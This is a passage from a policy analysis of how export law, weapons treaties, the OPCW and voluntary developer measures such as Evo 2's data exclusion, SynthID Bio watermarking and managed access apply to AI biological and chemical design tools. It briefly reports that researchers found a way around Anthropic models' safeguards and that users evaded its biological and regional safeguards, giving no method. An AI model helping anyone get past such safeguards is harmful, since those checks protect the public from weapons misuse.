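The exclusion for published software matters a great deal in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of those rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to get than the others. The sample is small and the danger ratings are judgements, but the findings suggest that a new licensing rule for exports of biological tools would fail to cover most of the tools it targeted unless lawmakers also changed the exclusion.

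Export law can be a greater burden for people who check models for danger. The US arms regulations, a stricter set of rules, cover biological agents modified for military use and require government authorisation for virtually any export of related technical data. According to an article in Lawfare, even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model might help with such an agent could raise a legal problem. Testing teams at AI companies are international, so these rules could slow the assessments that many biosecurity experts want.

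### Catch-all controls

Regulators cannot list a compound that does not exist yet, and lists go out of date. Export law therefore includes catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items based on the buyer's intended use.

In the United States, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it knows that the item will be used for designing, developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer from a deliberate refusal to look at the facts. An exporter also needs a licence if BIS has warned it of such a risk.

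Under Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation to export an unlisted item if its national authority has told it that the item may be intended for use in connection with chemical weapons. An exporter who is aware of such an intended use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

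These rules can apply to a design tool that no list mentions. Suppose a Boston software firm sells a molecule generator to a foreign institute, and the firm's emails show it knows the institute develops chemical weapons. The firm needs a licence, and BIS would refuse it. Neither the software's declared purpose nor its training compute makes a difference.

A seller rarely knows that a customer plans harmful work. Most foreign customers are drug companies and universities, and a firm that sees no warning signs may sell to them freely. If a customer later turns to harmful work without telling anyone, the firm has done nothing wrong. Export controls don't apply to a sale from Boston to Chicago because it is not an export, and the EU regulation doesn't treat a sale from Munich to Paris as an export either.

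The American catch-all also does not apply to published software, because it is not subject to the regulations. A separate US rule partly fills this gap by barring Americans from knowingly supporting foreign chemical or biological weapons programmes without a licence, even when the items involved fall outside the regulations. An American scientist who helped a foreign weapons institute run a model it had downloaded could break that rule, but the developer who had posted the model publicly normally would not.

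### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, the United States tried for the first time to put AI models themselves on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (13 January 2025) announced export controls on advanced computing chips and on the weights of certain closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights private.

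The AI diffusion rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models above that threshold if they were weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The reasoning was that a licence cannot restrict access to an ability that anyone can download.

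Molecular design tools, including the largest ESM3 model, fell far below the threshold. The rule was meant to keep the strongest general models, and the chips that train them, from rival states.

The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, with a formal notice to follow, and told its staff not to enforce it. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement. The difference between rescission and non-enforcement matters little to a company deciding whether to apply for a licence.

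### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the abandoned rule without adding a list entry. It sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. BIS uses such letters to require a particular exporter to get a licence for particular products. It has sent them to the chipmaker NVIDIA about sales to China, and it uses them increasingly often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

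The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The reported worry was hacking, after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

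Mayer Brown identified several new features of the order. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers.

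If the department's reading is right, it could do the same to a biological model at any time, because the regulations also let BIS send such letters about chemical and biological weapons risks. The larger versions of ESM3 run on their provider's servers, so a letter to the provider could cut off foreign users within hours, without anyone having to decide whether the model is general-purpose. Like an EU designation, though, a letter could not recall copies of the open version.

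This is probably the most direct power any American agency could use over a design tool, but it is crude. It depends on officials noticing a problem, it works one company at a time, and the courts may not accept it. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in its temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers could then at least tell in advance whether a rule applied to them.

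### Controls on biological instruments and data

Other recent measures deal with the data used to train biological models. On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments, including some mass spectrometers used to analyse whole proteins. Its *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) warns that biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools could strengthen the armed forces of countries of concern. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) explains that the instruments matter because they are good at generating large, detailed sets of biological data. The aim was to slow rivals' training of models by making good data harder to collect.

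Controlling exports of lab instruments that generate data is sensible, given that the National Academies committee considered a lack of data one of the main limits on dangerous models. The control is also indirect, because the same instruments are used in ordinary medical research and the rule does not cover data that already exists. The White House budget office approved a final version of the rule in December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025).

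A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China, Russia and four other countries. It covers human data and grew out of fears about spying, so it has little bearing on models of viruses or toxins.

In Europe, the proposed Biotech Act would create an advisory group to monitor new biosecurity risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The American interagency group set up in July 2026 has a similar monitoring role. None of these measures puts a biological design tool on a control list.

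### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention differs from export lists because its central definition depends on purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty allows and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

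The quantity test means that claiming a good purpose is not enough. A laboratory may lawfully make a few milligrams of a poison to test an antidote, but it would struggle to justify making tonnes for the same purpose.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which are easy to mistake for the definition. They decide which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check:

| Schedule | What it contains |
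|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals made or used as weapons, or closely related to them, with little or no peaceful use |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, usually small ones |
| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry makes in large quantities |

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or used as a weapon, even if it is not on the treaty's schedules. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that the schedules did not mention, which still breached the treaty. Member states added that family to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had changed the lists. A new toxic compound from a molecule generator is in the same position as that agent was in 2018. The ban applies as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon, but nobody has to declare it and inspectors have no particular reason to look for it.

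The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its 193 member states from ever developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else to do so. They must declare scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, along with plants that make other organic chemicals on a large scale, and accept inspections. They must also make it a crime for people, including their own citizens abroad, to do what the treaty forbids governments to do.

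National law can be narrower than the Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the US law that implements the Convention to charge a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and letterbox. The Supreme Court decided that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Prosecutors can still use the law against a serious attack, but the ruling shows that courts may not read the purpose test literally.

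### Why the treaty leaves out the software

The definition of a chemical weapon covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. A molecule generator fits none of these categories, so its developer does not have to make declarations, admit inspectors or ask who uses it.

The treaty's ban on developing chemical weapons could apply to a person who uses the software, even before any substance exists. Somebody who runs a generator to find a poison for an attack has arguably begun to develop a weapon, and US criminal law also covers anyone who knowingly develops one. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its software to warn people about misuse and did not make any of the molecules, so its exercise was lawful. A hostile user could commit a crime by running the same software with the same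 settings, and only evidence of intent would distinguish the two cases.

A developer who knowingly built a molecule generator for a weapons programme would be helping with an activity banned by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike most rules on medicines and research funding, the Convention can therefore apply at the design step, but only when a person has a prohibited purpose. It gives governments grounds to punish misuse but does little to make misuse harder.

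The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test. It bans developing, producing and keeping microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes. It covers toxins whatever their origin, which would include those designed by software. Toxins made as weapons also fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules, no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. In 2022, member states set up a working group to consider how to strengthen it, including how it should deal with scientific developments. The group held its ninth session in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

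### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, spent 2025 studying what AI means for its work. Its scientific advisory board had a temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries, which met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai and reported in March 2026.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses more concern about chemistry software than many of the chemists who commented on the 2022 demonstration did. Making highly toxic compounds used to require long practical experience, but the report finds that AI tools for planning chemical syntheses can now do part of that work and shorten the rest. It also raises concerns about automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that customers design remotely, though it notes that these are still most common in advanced research.

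The report gives the OPCW no authority over any of this, and states outright that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group thought that the OPCW could still be useful, for example by contributing to certification standards for chemistry software. Several of its 16 recommendations go in that direction:

- Keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and talk to those companies about the risks.
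- Work with national experts on a list of warning signs that would help authorities to recognise misuse.
- Monitor automated laboratories and build the expertise to assess them.
- Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

Seven others concern the OPCW's use of AI, such as processing governments' declarations, identifying chemicals from sensor readings and training inspectors. These are the most concrete parts of the report, which is understandable because the OPCW can buy software for itself but has no authority over software companies.

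The group recommends that the OPCW consider using AI to explore chemicals related to known warfare agents, because thousands of them might be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. This could help inspectors prepare for compounds that are not on any schedule. However, the OPCW, which answers to 193 governments, would then hold a list much like the one that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals decided not to refine. It would need strict rules about who could see the results, and the recommendation does not set any.

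### Checks on custom chemicals and on DNA orders

Many companies make chemicals to order, and drug developers rely on them to turn computer designs into samples. This is the point at which a small molecule becomes physical, so it is the obvious counterpart to a DNA order. The checks are much thinner:

| | DNA made to order | Chemicals made to order |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can compare an order with | Sequences of concern | Treaty schedules, export lists and lists of controlled drugs |
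| General US duty to check orders | Yes, for suppliers that want federally funded customers, once the November 2026 policy takes effect | None |
| Government testing of the checks | NIST will verify screening software | None comparable |
| Main legal risk for a careless supplier | Losing a place on the government's list | Breaking export law, or the laws on particular listed substances |

Responsible suppliers screen their customers and refuse suspicious orders, and any supplier that ships abroad must consider catch-all export controls. But a company that makes an unlisted compound for a domestic customer has no general duty to ask what it is for. Urbina and his colleagues criticized this in 2022.

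DNA screening would be difficult to copy for chemicals. It relies on resemblance to known sequences, but a small change to a molecule can make it harmless or far more toxic. A supplier could check each order against the schedules, which would catch old agents, but for new compounds it would have to use predicted toxicity. Screening by predicted toxicity would flag a lot of legitimate work, because many useful drugs are poisonous at some dose and cancer drugs are often meant to kill cells.

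Checking the customer is more promising because no one has to judge the molecule. The OPCW's group said that, among other measures, providers of chemistry software could verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before giving them access to the strongest tools. It also wanted technical filters to block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. These measures would all be voluntary. The group borrowed some of them from proposals for biological models, where the debate is further along.

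Automated laboratories that take orders over the internet make customer checks more urgent. The report cites a count by the research group RAND of 15 organisations that run such "cloud" laboratories. Their customers may never handle a chemical or buy any equipment, so authorities that watch purchases would see only part of the activity. But these laboratories have to log every job to run it. A government that wanted a checkpoint for small molecules could start by requiring them to check who their customers are and keep those logs, which would be far easier than asking thousands of chemists to predict which compounds are poisons.

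## Evo 2 and the safeguards developers choose for themselves

Export controls, funding conditions and DNA screening mostly leave developers free to decide what a design tool can do and who can have it. A few developers have chosen to limit their own tools. The best-documented case is Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download. Its developers excluded a large class of viruses from its training data, though no law required them to.

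### What Evo 2 does

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and scientists from three universities. Unlike ESM3, which learned from proteins, Evo 2 learned from DNA. In February 2025, the institute announced that it had trained the model on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans (Arc Institute, 2025). Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, and it was right more than 90% of the time in a test on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new DNA, up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome.

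Arc's researchers tested 285 bacteriophage genomes designed with Evo 2, and 16 of them produced viruses that multiplied and stopped their target bacteria from growing without harming unrelated strains, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year. The genomes have only 11 genes each, but Arc hopes that custom phages could one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

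Arc published the code, the weights and the training data. By the time *Nature* published the paper in 2026, people had downloaded the code more than 88,000 times, the models more than 100,000 times and the training data more than 48,000 times.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models seem not to cover Evo 2 or ESM3, because neither generates language. Evo 2 is also too small for the systemic-risk presumption. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual rule of thumb gives a training compute of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice that of the largest ESM3 but less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold. The American reporting rule for biological models had a much lower threshold, but President Trump revoked it a month before Arc released Evo 2.

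Arc openly released all of Evo 2, while EvolutionaryScale openly released only the smallest ESM3 model. Arc therefore had to build any limits it wanted into Evo 2 before release.

### What Arc left out

In its 2025 announcement, Arc described the omitted material as pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. In its 2026 account, it specified eukaryotic viruses, which infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Arc gave safety as the reason both times. It kept bacteriophages because they infect only bacteria.

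Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised on responsible development and release. She is also a co-author of the paper, so the advice came from inside the project. Neither of Arc's accounts mentions an outside body that could have delayed or refused the release.

Arc reported that leaving out the viruses made the model worse at handling human virus sequences and making predictions about them. When the team tried to get the model to produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". Arc added that more capable future models will need further safety work.

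That is much more than most developers publish, and it shows that the choice of training data can change what a biological model can do. But Arc ran the tests itself, and poor results on one set of tasks cannot establish that a model is useless for every harmful purpose. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey discussed below, also cautions in general terms that safeguards on openly released models may not be durable.

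The omission mainly hurts virologists. A model that worked well on human viruses could help them anticipate new variants or choose vaccine targets, and Evo 2 is less useful for that work than it might have been. Arc gave up fairly little, because the model still does well on the rest of biology. This may be part of the method's appeal to developers, and it is also why virologists might reasonably want a say in what gets left out.

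### Pledges, vetted users and watermarks

Developers have other ways to limit misuse, and these also depend on goodwill:

| Measure | How it works | Who bears the cost | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out data | The developer trains the model without certain sequences | Researchers who study the omitted organisms | Nothing |
| Community commitments | Scientists sign a public pledge | The signatories, who give up little | Their reputations |
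| Managed access | Only vetted users can run the tool | Whoever does the vetting, and users who have to wait | The host can cut off a user |
| Watermarking | The tool puts a hidden signature in its designs | The developer, and DNA suppliers that check for it | Nothing so far |

Protein designers drew up the best-known pledge in March 2024. David Baker, whose laboratory created RFdiffusion, helped organise it, and more than 90 scientists signed at the outset. They promised to avoid research likely to do more harm than good and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for hazardous sequences. The second promise is more concrete and easier to check. It goes further than the White House's November 2026 policy in one respect, because it applies no matter who pays for the DNA. But a signatory who buys from a cheaper supplier that doesn't screen breaks no rule and will probably never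 have to explain the purchase to anyone.

Halstead doubts that self-regulation can work well in this field because many scattered research groups would all have to cooperate, whereas only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots.

**Managed access** means that a developer or host lets only vetted people use a tool. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a similar suggestion in 2022, that developers keep models on their own servers. The most detailed plan is NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which sorts tools by risk level, sets criteria for legitimate users and describes how to verify users. NTI interviewed more than 20 experts for it, according to NTI's summary, *AIxBio*. Jaime Yassif, an adviser to NTI, said that developers could apply managed access only to the most powerful models. Most scientists would then notice no change.

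Vetting strangers is slow, and a university laboratory with no support staff is badly placed to do it. *Know Your Scientist*, a February 2026 paper, sensibly suggests that a host could rely on the judgement of a user's institution instead of guessing the user's intentions from what they type. Universities and companies already vet researchers when they hire, train and supervise them, and they run biosafety and ethics reviews. The paper also defends this arrangement by arguing that most designs are useless without laboratory work, which already requires an institution or a formal collaboration.

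That last claim is the weak point, because cloud laboratories make it less true unless they check their customers as well. Institutional vetting would also be hard on people doing honest work outside a recognised institution, such as the founders of very young companies. NTI wants hosting platforms to protect such users by applying transparent and consistent criteria.

Developers can use vetted access to share their models as well as to restrict them. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes the company and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs giving trusted researchers their latest AI systems to help design vaccines. Large companies can afford to run such schemes, and they already have a commercial reason to keep their best models on their own servers.

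Even well-funded access controls sometimes fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards, including one meant to keep out users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. Legitimate researchers will apparently evade restrictions that get in their way, which is a good argument for keeping restrictions few and quick to satisfy.

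Managed access comes too late for Evo 2. A host can refuse new users, but tens of thousands of people already have the model's files.

### SynthID Bio

Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *SynthID Bio*, announced Google DeepMind's watermark for biological designs on 30 September. A protein can usually tolerate different amino acids at many positions, so an algorithm can choose some of them in a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect. The pattern survives manufacture, so a laboratory can look for it in the physical protein. A second version marks the three-dimensional structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts.

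A watermark would be useless to drug developers if it stopped the protein from working. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DeepMind tested this by designing binders, which are proteins meant to attach to a particular target, for three targets: a growth factor, part of the coronavirus spike, and a protein that some cancer drugs block. Watermarked designs bound their targets as often and as tightly as unmarked ones. Three targets is a small sample, and binding is only one of the things proteins do. DeepMind calls detection near-perfect but gives no rate in its announcement.

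The signature is meant for DNA suppliers. A supplier that receives an unfamiliar sequence can't now tell whether it comes from an obscure natural organism or a design tool, and checking by hand can delay the customer's research. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a supplier with the key could confirm that a watermark is present and matches what the customer said about the order. If developers put the watermark only in tools with other safeguards, finding it suggests that the sequence is probably safe.

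A watermark would give suppliers new information, but only about honest customers. The absence of a watermark proves very little, because natural proteins and proteins from the great majority of design tools don't have one. NTI accepts that a watermark alone does not prevent deliberate misuse.

People also disagree about what a supplier should do on finding a watermark. NTI treats it as reassurance. Roy Sleator, a biologist at Munster Technological University, suggested in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* that it could flag engineered proteins for extra checks. NTI's reading makes more sense as long as the scheme is voluntary. If marked designs got more scrutiny than unmarked ones, customers would have a reason to avoid tools that add watermarks.

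Other experts told Live Science that people could still remove the SynthID Bio watermark, and DeepMind lists resistance to deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. DeepMind presents the watermark as one of several safeguards, along with customer vetting and protections built into the models. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who gave early feedback on the research, called SynthID Bio a "promising new addition" that could strengthen screening.

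DeepMind paid for the watermark's development and is giving the results away, including the code and laboratory data. It has also worked with Arc and Brian Hie's laboratory at Stanford, where part of the Evo team is based, to build the watermark into Evo 2. In early tests, a watermarked phage still worked in bacteria. Copies of Evo 2 that people downloaded earlier will not add the watermark, and it does not apply to small molecules.

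### How common safeguards are

Arc's care is unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, used language models to search about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. These include leading chatbots, which Epoch AI counts as general-purpose tools for biologists. Sentinel Bio paid for the work.

Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Most of the models with safeguards were chatbots. About 95% of chatbots had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

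The small percentages amount to about 17 specialised biological models with any safeguard. Roughly 11 of those used safety training after the main training, and about six filtered their training data, as Arc did. Only about one screened users' requests or the model's answers while it was running, which is the method chatbot makers favour. That method requires a company to run the model on its own servers, and only 3.8% of the models in the survey are available solely in that way. Far more developers share their work, with 58% publishing the code needed to run the model and 46% the training data.

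These figures probably understate the use of safeguards somewhat. Epoch AI used software to find models that appeared to have safeguards, then checked each one by hand, so it could have missed some that the software didn't flag. Developers may also take precautions without writing about them, and the survey provides little information about what drug companies build for internal use.

Most biological models probably need no safeguard, because they do narrow jobs that would be of little interest to anyone planning harm. A low rate of safeguards is therefore not alarming in itself. The more important figure is how many of the risky models have none, and finding it requires someone to judge the risk.

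RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to do so in their Global Risk Index. They assessed 57 leading tools and gave each a colour, as RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* explains:

| Rating | Meaning | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Needs a case-by-case assessment | 15 | 26% |
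| Neither | | 29 | 51% |

The assessors who compiled the index considered what a tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. They found that eight of the 13 most worrying tools (61.5%) were fully open source. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the assessors did not disclose which tools they had assessed.

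The ratings rest on expert judgement about published capabilities, not on experiments, and outsiders cannot check them without knowing the tools' names. They still help estimate how widely a rule would apply. If a careful search finds 13 tools of high concern among the leading ones, a rule aimed at those would affect perhaps a few dozen research groups, while a rule for all biological AI would affect well over a thousand models.

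RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, with a public summary and fuller details for trusted government officials. It also plans an online calculator where developers can enter a model's characteristics and release plans to get an estimate of its risk and suggestions for safeguards. Using it will be voluntary, and RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. For a small laboratory with no biosecurity expert, the calculator could be the most practical help available.

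### Testing before release

Some people want to require safeguards instead of leaving them to developers. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already proposed measures ranging from risk assessment and transparency to access controls, and warned that rules written for language models would fit biological tools badly.

The most obvious duty would be to test a tool for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar duty for the most advanced AI developers, who would test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Halstead thought a few especially risky biological tools might one day need government approval before publication.

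The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure the danger well, because making a suspect design and searching for one by computer are both unsafe. Many tool developers have warned, in a passage Halstead quotes, that evaluations "should be undertaken with precaution to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse".

Arc's tests suggest a partial way around this, because measuring how well a model handles known viruses doesn't require designing anything new. A poor score is mildly reassuring, though a good score would not prove that the model could design anything that worked.

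Halstead wanted governments to review published papers. Such reviews are safe and inexpensive, and they seem well worth doing, but they can't serve as a check before release because most of the evidence is published at the same time as the tool.

Compulsory testing would also fall largely on universities, which produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, often through small groups. Evaluating every model would mostly produce paperwork about harmless software. Halstead points out that developers who found the rules too burdensome could move to another country.

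### Controlling the data

Another approach is to control the most sensitive training data. The 2026 *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI* examines who should be able to use biological data. A 2026 commentary, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, presents the article as a companion to NTI's plan for the tools.

The case for data controls is stronger than the case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI concluded that the supply and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than compute does, and the National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion about the most dangerous abilities. Evo 2 provides some direct evidence, since leaving viruses out of its training data made it measurably worse at tasks involving them. A data rule would also spare small developers from judging their own models, because they would only need permission to use certain datasets.

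It would hinder useful research, though, and could do so severely. Models learn about dangerous viruses from the same sequences that public health laboratories share to track outbreaks and update vaccines, where speed matters a great deal. Most of these sequences have also been public for years, and no rule can withdraw them.

A narrow rule could avoid much of the damage by covering only the most dangerous new data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus to the harm it does. Few laboratories produce such data, and in the United States the July 2026 policy already puts many of the experiments that produce it under review. The rule would still limit open science, because other researchers could not freely check the results.

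NTI thinks developers could adopt some safeguards without a law. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that keeping virus and toxin data out of training might prevent dangerous designs. The suggestion was tentative, and Arc's experience since then supports about that much confidence.

### Duties for the few riskiest tools

The proposal that answers the most objections would place duties on the developers of a few listed tools and leave nearly every other developer alone. Designating ESM3 under the EU's AI Act would be one way to do this. Judging by RAND's totals, the list could be short, and a small university group working on enzymes would never hear from the regulator.

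But somebody has to write the list. RAND withholds the names of tools, and Epoch AI removes the details of safeguards from its public database. Both are sensible precautions, since a public list of the riskiest tools would also help people who want to misuse them. But people normally need to know whether a law applies to them. A regulator could solve part of the problem by notifying each developer in confidence, but then nobody outside could judge whether it had chosen fairly. Publishing the criteria without the names might be a tolerable compromise, if the criteria can be clear without helping people misuse the tools.

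Eight of the 13 tools of highest concern are already fully open, so new duties would mostly affect later versions. Developers can keep building on the old ones, and about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of earlier models.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have so far been more cautious than any of these proposals. The Congressional Research Service describes three Senate bills that deal with AI and biology:

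- **S. 3952** would have NIST write standards and evaluation tools for AI, support research and promote innovation. It also has provisions meant to guard against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and similar threats.
- **S. 4363** would have the next national biodefence assessment consider the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant legal powers.
- **S. 4069** would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models.

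These are mostly tasks for government agencies, and none of the summaries includes a duty on the developers of design tools. Unlike data controls, S. 4069 would make biological data easier to train on. Better-organised data would help medical research, and the standards could in principle also identify sensitive datasets, though that does not seem to be the bill's main purpose.

The objection to the other two bills is that nobody can act on an assessment until it is finished, and meanwhile developers keep publishing models that nobody can recall. Supporters could fairly reply that a duty to evaluate tools means little until someone has worked out how to evaluate them, which is roughly what S. 3952 would pay NIST to do. Like the screening bills, all three will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.
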